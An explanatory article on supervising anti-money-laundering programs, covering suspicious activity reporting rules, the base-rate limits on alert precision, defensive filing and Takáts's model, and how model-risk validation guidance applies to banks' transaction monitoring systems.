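# What financial regulators learned from supervising machine learning in anti-money-laundering compliance

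## How banks monitor transactions, score customers and report suspicion

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. Much of that money passes through banks, so most governments require banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report anything suspicious to the state. A bank does this through an anti-money-laundering (AML) program, which consists of the policies, systems, staff and testing it must have to detect and report suspected laundering. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms, check whether the program is good enough and can order changes or impose penalties.

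Software has done much of the monitoring for decades, mostly by applying rules that people wrote. Since about 2018, some banks have also used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. According to the New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024), some of the largest firms had invested heavily in it by March 2024. Most smaller firms had held back because of the cost and because they could not tell how much credit they would get from supervisors. Supervisors had to judge systems whose workings were hard to see, in a field where nobody could easily check the results. Anyone trying to oversee more capable AI faces similar problems, which is why the banking experience interests people outside banking.

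### One customer, from new account to police file

Suppose a company with two car washes wants an account at a US bank. Federal rules require the bank to get the company's name, business address and taxpayer number before opening the account, and to verify its identity within a reasonable time afterwards (*Subpart B—Programs*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the US code of regulations). The bank must also identify the people who own at least 25 percent of the company. In November 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes these rules and receives banks' reports, proposed changing how often banks collect this ownership information, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

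The bank uses these facts to build a customer risk score, which rates how likely the customer is to be involved in financial crime. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the US banking agencies agree on common procedures, covers this step in *Customer Due Diligence*, a chapter of its manual for bank examiners. The bank weighs the products the customer uses, the kind of business it runs and the places where it operates. No single factor has to determine the score, and each bank may choose its own categories. A car wash takes a lot of cash, which raises its score somewhat, but a local owner and modest turnover lower it. The bank uses the score to decide how much information to request and how closely to monitor the customer from then on. It also records the activity it expects in the account and later compares the company's transactions with that baseline,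 so a mistake at this stage affects every later step.

The next step is transaction monitoring, the automated screening of transactions for patterns that may indicate crime. Some months after opening its account, the company deposits $9,400, $9,700, $9,200 and $9,600 in cash on four different days of one week. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, and splitting a sum to stay under that threshold, called structuring, is itself an offence. The monitoring system raises an alert, which only sends the case to someone for review.

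A first reviewer compares the deposits with the customer's file. The file may show that the company's insurer covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises, so a manager deposits the cash whenever it nears that limit. If so, the reviewer closes the alert. If the file offers no such explanation, the case goes to an investigator, who checks the company's other accounts and outside material such as press reports. The investigator may find that most of the money leaves within a day for a newly formed foreign firm with no connection to the car wash business. The investigator then writes a recommendation, and a designated person or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime to the national financial intelligence unit (FinCEN in the US).

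The test for filing stands in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A US bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to hide that it does;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

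Four deposits just under $10,000 do not meet this test by themselves. US agencies confirmed in October 2025 that a bank has to report possible structuring only when it has at least reason to suspect an intent to evade cash reporting (quoted in NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, 2025). The deposits and the unexplained transfers abroad would very likely be enough together.

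The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to the FFIEC's guidance for examiners, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, this period begins only once a proper review has found the activity suspicious, because legitimate events such as an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert. The bank should finish that review within a reasonable time, which varies with the case.

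After a bank files a report, law enforcement, not the bank, has to establish whether a crime took place and which one. Investigators can search FinCEN's database for a suspect they already have, or open a case because of a report. FinCEN also analyses reports in bulk. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), it identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital-asset investment scams, drawing on 33,904 reports. In the Netherlands, the financial intelligence unit adds information to what banks send and passes on to the police only what it considers suspicious itself. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can keep watching it, but in the US the bank decides whether to do so.

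### What the law requires and who checks it

US law requires a bank to run a compliance program, not to catch every launderer, and the FFIEC tells examiners that no bank can detect and report all the illicit transactions that pass through it. The program must include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training, and risk-based procedures for knowing customers and monitoring them. Examiners look mainly at whether these work. They may pull individual cases to test the process, but if a bank followed a sound process and decided not to file, they should not criticise the decision unless the failure is significant or shows bad faith. The agencies have proposed new program rules, which were not final in late October 2026. The law also protects a bank from civil liability for filing a report, whereas missing one can bring a penalty. This imbalance encourages defensive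 filing, in which banks report weakly suspicious activity mainly to avoid penalties.

In the US, one supervisor typically examines a bank's whole process, from onboarding customers to filing suspicious activity reports. FinCEN holds the legal power to examine and delegates it to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for nationally chartered banks, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for state-chartered banks, and the National Credit Union Administration for federally insured credit unions. State authorities, such as New York's Department of Financial Services, also examine banks. Bank examinations don't cover what the police do with a report after the bank files it.

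National supervisors in the European Union currently examine banks under national laws. From 10 July 2027 a single rulebook, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will apply directly. *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024) requires a bank to report promptly to the financial intelligence unit of the member state where it is established, whatever the amount, whereas the US has a $5,000 floor. Banks must generally hold back a suspect transaction until they have reported it. If the unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days, they may proceed after assessing the risk themselves. They must also update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on all others at least every five years, whereas US banks update mainly when something changes. A new EU authority, AMLA (2025), will directly supervise 40 of the most complex high-risk firms from 2028, and national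 supervisors will continue to examine the rest. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA issues reporting package for the identification of provisionally eligible obliged entities* (2026) outlines how national supervisors have been collecting the data for choosing the 40.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks' AML controls at every step up to the report, and banks send their reports to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit within the National Crime Agency. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires individual staff, as well as the firm's reporting officer, to report suspicion. An employee who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to pass it on can commit a crime. A bank that wants to carry out a suspect transaction can ask the agency for consent, and may assume it has consent if the agency does not reply within seven working days.

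### A fixed rule and a learned score

The system that flagged the car wash could have been very simple. A bank might write a rule that raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within seven days. Anyone can read such a rule and see what kind of crime it targets and why it fired. But a launderer who guesses the rule can avoid it by depositing $6,900 at a time. The rule also cannot distinguish the manager with the full safe from the company that sends its takings abroad, because it checks only one kind of behaviour. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper based on its members' experience, likewise says that rules produce many alerts with innocent explanations and can miss more complicated schemes.

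To build a learned score, a bank assembles features for each past customer, which are measurements such as weekly cash deposits, the share of money that leaves within a day, the countries it goes to, or regular payments to the tax office. It also attaches a label, for instance whether the bank ended up filing a report. An algorithm finds the combinations of features that were associated with a report and uses them to score every current customer. Several kinds of model can do this, and some need no labels. A score above a threshold generates an alert. The car wash with the full safe might score low, since its deposits have been steady for years and it pays its taxes and suppliers from the same account. The other would score high because it combines cash deposits just under the limit with quick transfers abroad, even if neither would have triggered an alert alone.

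A bank can use such a score to generate alerts, or it can keep its rules and score the alerts they produce. In the second case, the system closes low-scoring alerts without human review, so the bank has to decide in advance how much suspicious behaviour it is prepared to miss. The Dutch banks stress, however, that human analysts still make the decision to report, whether a rule or a model raised the alert.

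The labels are the weak point because they record what the bank's own staff decided in the past. The Dutch paper acknowledges that there is no gold standard, because neither a filed report nor a closed account proves that a customer was laundering money. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what analysts would have reported, and laundering that nobody noticed goes into the training data as normal behaviour. A customer's history can mislead simpler systems too. The FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing shop that has always deposited large amounts of currency. The deposits are consistent with the shop's own past, but a business of that type should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers.

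### Precision, recall and the base rate

A false positive is an alert or report about innocent activity, and a false negative is criminal activity that the monitoring system or the bank fails to flag. Two ratios measure these errors. Recall is the share of all criminal cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are criminal. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

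The precision a detector can achieve depends heavily on how rare the crime is. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its detector catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 launderers and 9,990 other customers, so its precision, the share of flagged customers who are launderers, is about 8%.

| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Total |
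|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. More than nine alerts in ten concern innocent people. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of launderers among all customers, here 0.1%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent customers whom the detector flags.

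Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% cuts the false alerts to 4,995 but raises precision only to about 15%. Catching every launderer while the false-alarm rate stays at 1% brings precision to 9%. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent customer in 1,100. A high proportion of false alerts therefore does not by itself show that a system is bad, and analysts may still dismiss most of the alerts they review even after a large improvement in the technology.

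A good customer risk score helps more, because it raises the base rate in the group being checked. Suppose the bank can pick out 20,000 higher-risk customers who include 400 of the launderers. The original detector, applied to this group alone, raises 360 true alerts and 196 false ones, a precision of about 65%. But the other 600 launderers are among the 980,000 customers whom the bank has decided to watch less closely.

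Overall accuracy, the share of customers classified correctly, is nearly useless here because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of customers, compared with about 99.0% for the detector in the table.

The example also assumes ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of who was really laundering money, which no bank has. Banks instead usually count an alert as a false positive if staff closed it without filing a report. A report about an innocent customer therefore counts as a success, and an alert about a launderer counts as a false alarm if a reviewer wrongly closed it. The Dutch banks measure recall against cases worth investigating. The possible target of 95% they mention covers only the cases they know about, so true recall could be much lower.

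Precision in this limited sense is easy to measure because staff review the alerts anyway. Measuring recall requires searching for what the system missed. The usual method is below-threshold testing, in which analysts review a sample of activity that scored too low for an alert. In the example, 100 launderers remain among 989,110 unflagged customers. If analysts examined 1,000 of those customers at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of including a launderer, and they might not recognise one if they did. Sampling just under the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, improves the odds but reveals little about launderers with very low scores. The Dutch banks also say that samples tend to be small because analysts are scarce, and that reviewers often use a shortened procedure.

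### What a bank may tell the customer

The customer could often clear up a false alarm quickly, but the law restricts what the bank can say to them. A US bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists. Even if subpoenaed, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN. It must also not say when there is no report, because if banks could freely deny having filed one, a refusal to answer would reveal that a report exists.

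FinCEN and the four federal banking agencies restated the reasons for this secrecy on 2 September 2026, in *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. Disclosure could alert suspects and damage investigations, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file. The agencies also wanted to correct excessive caution, after banks had asked how much they could tell customers in fraud cases. The secrecy covers the report and not the underlying facts, so the bank may ask the car-wash company why it made four deposits and where the money came from. It may also discuss the dates and amounts, and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. All of this is allowed even if a sensible customer could guess from the conversation that a report exists, but the bank may not confirm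 the guess. The statement creates no new rights or duties, and it does not require a bank to explain itself.

The coming EU ban is broader, forbidding a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer, is assessing the customer's transactions for suspicion, or may carry out a laundering analysis. The same regulation lets customers obtain an explanation of decisions that involve automated processing or AI, such as a refusal to open an account, and challenge those decisions, but this right does not cover suspicion reports. Banks will find it awkward to comply with both provisions when they close an account for the same reasons they gave in a report. In the UK, tipping off a customer about a report is a criminal offence if it is likely to prejudice an investigation.

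Unless the bank questions the customer before filing a report, an innocent customer has no chance to correct it, and the bank will keep counting the alert as a success.

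## Penalties for missed reports and the growth of defensive filing, 1996 to 2018

The suspicious activity report dates from 1 April 1996, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary of the statistics by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 already required US banks to report large cash transactions, but launderers got round it by splitting their deposits into smaller amounts. The new report relied instead on the bank's judgement. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the authorities deliberately left suspicion vague, so that criminals could not plan around a definition and banks had to keep learning how laundering worked. The vagueness also meant that a bank could never be sure the authorities would later agree with its decision to close a case.

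Between 1997 and 2000 banks' filings rose by about 20,000 reports a year. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, and casinos, money transmitters and other kinds of firm also had to file. From 2001 to 2004 banks' filings rose by about 45,000 a year, and the total for all firms by about 121,000 a year. *SARs Rising* (2005), in the newsletter Compliance Action, describes a burst of reports after the attacks, then a slowdown, then a new rise from the spring of 2003. It attributes the new rise to the newly included firms, the war in Iraq, publicity about the reports and fear of penalties.

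### Riggs and AmSouth

The fear of being fined for missed reports was fairly new. By Takáts's count, FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004.

Riggs was a Washington bank with about $6 billion in assets and $427 million in equity, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2004). In May 2004 it agreed to pay $25 million for what FinCEN (2004) called willful, systemic violations, which it neither admitted nor denied. It had failed to monitor and report tens of millions of dollars in cash transactions through Saudi-controlled accounts, which investigators were examining for links to terrorism. Experts called the fine the largest ever for such violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Riggs Bank $25 Million*. Riggs later pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious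 transactions, some in accounts of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and paid another $16 million. Fox News reported that the judge had at first wondered whether that sum was "just a business expense".

AmSouth, an Alabama bank, agreed to pay $50 million in October 2004. The case arose from an alleged Ponzi scheme whose two organisers owed about 50 investors $15 million when they defaulted in 2002, according to American Banker's *AmSouth Paying $50M in BSA Case*. AmSouth employees had raised concerns, yet the bank filed its report two years after it should have known. FinCEN (2004) and the Federal Reserve imposed $10 million of the total as a civil penalty, and the rest settled a criminal case. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* describes a fragmented program in which parts of the bank had information about suspicious activity that never reached the compliance staff.

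Both banks were therefore penalised for programs that did not work, not for one reasonable judgement that turned out wrong. In principle, a bank with a sound program had little to fear, but Takáts doubts that banks could rely on this. He notes that although the formal charge concerns procedures, the authorities test those procedures by asking whether the bank reported what looks suspicious in hindsight.

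In the same month as the AmSouth penalty, FinCEN's director, William Fox, complained to a conference of bankers and lawyers about "defensive filing" on activity that "really is not suspicious" (BankersOnline, *FinCEN Director Bewails "Defensive Filing"*). In May 2005 he told a House committee that many institutions were reporting activity below the legal standard. He said the year's total would far exceed 700,000 and that the excess reports were diluting the database (BankersOnline, *FinCEN Addresses Two BSA Concerns*). Banks were increasingly convinced that they could avoid scrutiny if they "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", according to a FinCEN document from that year quoted by Takáts. In one well-known false report, a bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

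The authorities then tried to reassure the banks. The Justice Department centralised decisions about prosecuting them, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency indicated in a memo, which Takáts believes it leaked on purpose, that it had no zero-tolerance policy. This may have worked for a while. According to American Banker's *Defying Forecasts, SAR Filings Didn't Spike*, the predicted surge did not come, and FinCEN's next director, Robert Werner, told reporters that defensive filing was no longer an issue, though some observers were less sure.

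### When filing is cheaper than silence

The incentive is simple enough to write down. Let *p* be the chance that some activity is criminal, *c* the cost of filing a report, and *L* the penalty the bank can expect if it stays silent and the activity is criminal. A bank that cares only about its own costs files when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

Suppose that when a bank fails to report a crime, there is a 1% chance that the authorities discover the crime, blame the bank and fine it $10 million. The expected penalty is then $100,000. If a report costs $100, the bank files whenever it sees more than a 0.1% chance of crime.

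At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 borderline reports concern innocent activity. In the earlier example, 0.1% of the bank's million customers laundered money, so a bank facing these numbers would be close to reporting a customer picked at random. The calculation leaves out the legal test, which is whether the bank has reason to suspect, and the burden on other people, such as the investigator who reads the report or the customer whose name goes into a police database.

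Raising the penalty tenfold lowers the threshold to 0.01%, and so does cutting the cost of a report to $10. Penalties did rise a great deal after 2004. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in a single year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Filing is cheap for the bank because it has already paid for the investigation by the time it decides whether to file. FinCEN estimated in the 2000s that completing the form took between half an hour and three hours.

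Nobody publishes the expected penalty, and banks may overestimate it. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners cited about 23% of banks for violations each year from 2015 to 2018. Only a small percentage of those violations involved weaknesses in the program itself, the kind that can force a formal enforcement action. But examiners can also put pressure on a bank without fining it. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in January 2018, presents the industry's view that examiners never learn which reports helped the police, so they grade banks on things they can count, such as the number of alerts and reports filed. If Baer is right, a bank has reason to keep its numbers up even when it thinks a large fine is very unlikely.

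### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The threshold rule explains why banks file a lot. It doesn't explain why that would be harmful, since the police could in principle ignore the weak reports. Takáts's model supplies a reason, and he published a later version in a law and economics journal in 2011. It has one bank, one government and one transaction:

- The transaction is laundering with probability α, which is below one half.
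- The bank can pay *m* to monitor it. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ, which is above one half. A bank that has not monitored cannot report.
- Having seen the signal, the bank decides whether to report, at cost *c*.
- The government sees only whether there is a report. It then chooses an investigation effort *I*, which is the probability that it finds out the truth, at a cost of *k* × *I*².
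- If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. Reporting an innocent transaction carries no fine.

A bank's staff see more than they can convey in a short report. Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what they saw, so the government cannot spare a bank from a penalty when it made a reasonable judgment on weak evidence.

The government's ideal investigative effort, *I* = *q* × ρ*h* ÷ 2*k*, is proportional to *q*, the chance of laundering given what the bank did. Here *h* is the harm from laundering, and ρ is the share of that harm that a prosecution repairs.

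In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and gets a signal about each one that is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 80 of the laundering transactions and 180 innocent ones, so 31% of the high-signal group is laundering. Of the 740 transactions with a low signal, 20 are laundering, or 2.7%. The example also assumes that ρ*h* ÷ 2*k* equals 1, so that the government's effort equals the chance of crime.

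If the bank reports only high signals, the government learns the truth about 80 of the 260 reported transactions and finds about 25 launderers. It also learns the truth about roughly 20 unreported transactions and finds half a launderer among them on average. If the bank reports all 1,000, the government can't tell the transactions apart, and each has a 10% chance of involving crime. It again learns the truth about 100 transactions but finds only 10 launderers, the same number as with no reports at all.

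Which of these happens depends on the fine. The bank reports a low-signal transaction when the chance of laundering, times the chance of discovery, times the fine, exceeds the cost of reporting. This is the threshold rule again, and it gives a ceiling:

*F*(max) = *c* ÷ (β₀ × *I*₀),

where β₀ is the chance of laundering after a low signal and *I*₀ is the government's effort on unreported transactions. There is also a floor, because the fine has to make monitoring worthwhile:

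*F*(min) = (*s* × *c* + *m*) ÷ (α × δ × *I*₀),

where *s* is the share of transactions with a high signal. The top line is what the bank spends on average on monitoring and reporting, and the bottom line is how much this lowers its chance of a fine. With $100 for a report and $50 for monitoring, the floor in the example is about $35,000 and the ceiling about $137,000. Between them the bank reports selectively. Above the ceiling it reports everything. With a low enough fine it does not bother to monitor. Prosecutions therefore rise and then fall as fines go up, and society ends up worse off under very high fines than under none, because banks spend money on monitoring and reports that tell the government nothing.

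Takáts concludes from this that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crime harder, which raises the bank's chance of getting caught, so an unchanged fine may push the expected penalty over the ceiling. He therefore thinks the heavier fines under the Patriot Act may have been a mistake. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

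His most original remedy is a fee for each report. In the threshold rule above, adding a $900 fee to the $100 cost would raise the filing threshold from 0.1% to 1%. Each extra report makes the others a little less informative, and the fee makes the bank pay for that effect. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole and keep the incentive. But a fee also raises the minimum fine needed to make banks report, so fines must not fall too far at the same time.

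The model has an awkward implication for better technology. A more accurate signal widens the range of fines that work, while cheaper reporting narrows it. No fine works at all unless

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ),

which in the example means that monitoring may cost at most 2.7 times as much as a report. If software cut the cost of a report to $10 while monitoring stayed at $50 and was no more accurate, no fine would produce selective reporting. Takáts foresaw this in general terms and recommended raising the fee as reporting gets cheaper.

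The model assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists, and how far the model applies depends mostly on that assumption. Real reports contain names, account numbers and a narrative, and investigators can search them. A weak report about an unrelated person takes up very little of an investigator's time if it never comes up in a search. The dilution is therefore worst where people read each report as it arrives, and much milder where they search the reports only when they need to.

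Takáts's evidence from the US is suggestive at best. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while reports and fines kept rising. But he counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, and police also use the reports in fraud, drug and tax cases. He also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. He calls the evidence scattered and presents his remedies as suggestions for debate.

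Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) provide a better test, from Italy, in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*. They used confidential data on inspections and on the quantity and quality of each bank's reports to compare changes at inspected banks with changes at others over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against the idea that added pressure always produces low-quality reports. It is compatible with Takáts's model if pressure on Italian banks was still low enough that more of it improved the information they reported. The finding doesn't show whether the same was true of US banks after fines many times larger.

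### Millions of reports and few calls back

FinCEN received just over 3.1 million suspicious activity reports in almost ten years, from the first filing to the end of 2005. It now receives more than that every year. Filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.6 million, 4.7 million and 4.8 million in the next three years. Forvis Mazars counts 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% on 2024. The fiscal year ends in September, but a three-month shift cannot explain a gap of 700,000, so it is unsafe to mix the two series. Only about 2.2 million of the 4.1 million came from banks and credit unions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45% of that year's reports to ten filers.

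The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) filed in the UK nearly doubled in four years, according to Paley, Ullah and Simon's *Reach for the SARs*, and peaked at about 901,000 in the year to March 2022. It then fell to 872,048 in 2023-24 and 866,616 in 2024-25, the latest year in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The number fell even though the UK kept its criminal penalties for staff who fail to report, so harsh penalties do not make filings rise every year.

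The best-known figures on what happens to suspicious activity reports in the United States come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. It covers the work in 2017 of 19 banks with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. The banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. They reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up with questions about a median of 4% of reports. The banks had also classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. A median of roughly 6% of these customers became the subject of a report, and 0.3% the subject of a police inquiry.

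The 4% figure is a median across only the banks that recorded inquiries, which may differ from the rest. The Bank Policy Institute later omitted both qualifications when it wrote that only about 4% of the 640,000 reports led to any follow-up, which the survey does not establish. The institute also has an interest in showing that its members' spending is wasteful. Still, the number of alerts per report comes from the banks' own counts and is consistent with the common estimate that over 90% of alerts are false positives.

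### How the police use the reports

Police agencies and FinCEN object that follow-up contact is the wrong thing to count. An investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank, which then never learns that anyone looked at it. A report may also go unused for years until its subject appears in another case. In fiscal 2025 authorised users ran about 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's search tool, and agencies that hold the data in their own systems ran more than 61 million.

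According to IRS (2026), the US tax service's criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In nearly 80% of their investigations, the main subject had at least one suspicious activity report, and 11.7% of investigations began with a filing of some kind, usually one of these reports. They also lead or take part in teams in all 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to review reports and assign leads, so people read some reports without already having a suspect.

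GAO's audits broadly support the police view that the reports are useful. In 2009 it found that use of the reports was increasing. For its 2020 audit it surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand an existing case. Agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. Only 1% of local police agencies had direct access, compared with more than 85% of federal ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

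These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that the reports are useless. But they show how often investigations involve reports, while the banks' complaint is about how few reports are used, and the two measures can differ widely. FBI figures for fiscal 2025 cover both. In the bureau's program for complex financial crime, 38.8% of active investigations had a link to a suspicious activity or cash report. Across the five programs that FinCEN lists, the subjects of investigations appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed. The true share must be higher, because other agencies also use the reports and some of the remaining reports will match a suspect later. Even if it were several times higher, most reports would still have no known use.

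A report can also be linked to a case without having contributed to it. The tax investigators had a 98% conviction rate in cases with filings, but without the rate for comparable cases that had none, this does not show whether the filings helped. Some reports probably repeat what the police already knew. In FinCEN's user survey, 86% of respondents said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, but the survey drew only about 1,400 responses, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit its value.

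British consent requests come closer to a measured result, because in each one a firm asks the agency for a decision. In 2024-25 banks and other firms sent about 57,700 requests to go ahead with a suspect transaction. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, these led to 2,048 measures such as account freezes, or about one for every 28 requests. A single request accounted for more than a quarter of the £383 million involved. Nobody could have known beforehand that it would matter so much, which is a fair argument for tolerating many reports that lead to no action. But in these cases the firm was worried enough to stop and ask, and they make up less than 7% of British reports.

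The dispute over defensive filing depends on how much the weakest reports are worth, which nobody has measured. The average report could be valuable even if the last million add nothing. GAO's 2020 audit comes closest to addressing this. It cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling the dollar threshold would have removed 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018, and police agencies said that losing them would harm their investigations. But a higher threshold removes the cases involving the least money, which are not necessarily the least suspicious.

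The growth in filings doesn't show whether banks filed defensively either. Fear of penalties would increase filings, but so would more fraud, better detection, cheaper filing or a longer list of firms that have to report, and all of these may have happened at once. To separate these causes, someone would have to follow a random sample of reports, including weak ones, for several years and record whether each contributed to a case. The agencies have never collected this data. In 2019, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that banks did not get regular or widespread feedback on whether their reports were useful. According to a 2022 GAO audit quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, this is because law enforcement agencies largely do not record when they use a report or how the case ends, so FinCEN has little to pass on.

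## Model risk guidance applied to monitoring systems, 2011 to 2021

Banks struggle to test the software that leads to suspicious activity reports because hardly anyone records what becomes of the reports. US supervisors already had a standard method for checking banks' quantitative models. They wrote it mainly for models that price loans, value investments or estimate losses, but over the 2010s examiners came to apply it to transaction monitoring too.

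The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026.

### A model and its three tests

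The 2011 guidance defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model has components for input, processing and reporting, the last of which puts the estimates into a form the business can use. A method that takes in expert opinions still counts as a model if it produces numbers.

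Model risk is the harm that can follow when people act on a model's output and the output is wrong, or when they use a sound model for something it does not suit. Banks manage this risk partly through validation, a critical check by people independent enough to be objective. It has three elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the data and the assumptions, and see how much the output moves when they change an input slightly (sensitivity analysis).
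- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks that the model still runs as designed and still suits its customers and products. It compares the model with alternatives, which the guidance calls benchmarking, and studies overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or reversed the output.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the output with what actually happened. In back-testing, it does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

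The bank should review each model at least once a year and validate material changes before it uses them.

The Federal Reserve and OCC encouraged the people who use a model every day to question it, but gave several reasons for not relying on them to validate it. Users may not question a model that has little effect on their own results or is expensive to change. They also tend to object to results that hurt them and accept favourable ones. Validators should therefore have no stake in whether the model passes, and they need enough skill to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

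The argument is stronger for monitoring systems than for most of the models the agencies had in mind. A trading desk with a bad pricing model will eventually lose money and notice. But a compliance department that sets its thresholds too high has fewer alerts to review, and the launderers it misses won't report the error. The department may sincerely believe that the system works well, because nothing in its daily work suggests otherwise.

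### Sixty rules and the reasons for them

One banker reported that examiners treated the bank's roughly 60 monitoring rules as a single model and expected the bank to validate each one. Rowe and Strand (2021) gave this example when they wrote to the agencies on behalf of the American Bankers Association.

Suppose one of the 60 rules is the cash-deposit rule described earlier. To test its conceptual soundness, a validator would ask why the rule starts at $7,000 and why it needs three deposits in seven days. If every rule has three such settings, the bank has 180 numbers to justify. The validator would also check whether the rules cover the risks in the bank's own risk assessment, and whether all the relevant transactions reach the system. If a cash machine labelled deposits with a code the software did not recognise, the rule would miss those deposits.

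Most of this guidance works for monitoring systems. An independent check is most clearly useful for finding problems such as an incomplete data feed, which a reviewer can discover without knowing who is laundering money. Thresholds are harder to check. In a letter answering the same consultation, the Bank Policy Institute (2021) said that banks often have to set them from their staff's experience and the results of past investigations, and that quantitative tests frequently have little bearing on such judgments.

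Rowe and Strand add that banks have not emphasised sensitivity analysis, except for customer risk scores, because the systems are deterministic, meaning that the same transactions always produce the same alerts. This is a weak reason, because a deterministic rule can still be very sensitive to its threshold. A bank can test this by rerunning last year's transactions with the rule starting at $6,500. The rerun will show how many more alerts the bank would have had, but not whether those alerts were worth having.

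### No outside benchmark

Ongoing monitoring also begins with checks that any bank can do, such as confirming that the data are still complete and that nobody has changed the code without permission. Overrides, in which staff set aside a model's output, are harder to interpret. Under the guidance, a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision. In the survey of 19 large banks mentioned earlier, staff filed one report for every 25 alerts and dismissed the other 96%. That rate would be strong evidence against a loan model, but not against a system that searches for something as rare as laundering. Without a normal rate for comparison, a bank can spot a rule whose alerts staff always dismiss, but it can't easily tell whether a 96% dismissal rate across the whole system is too high.

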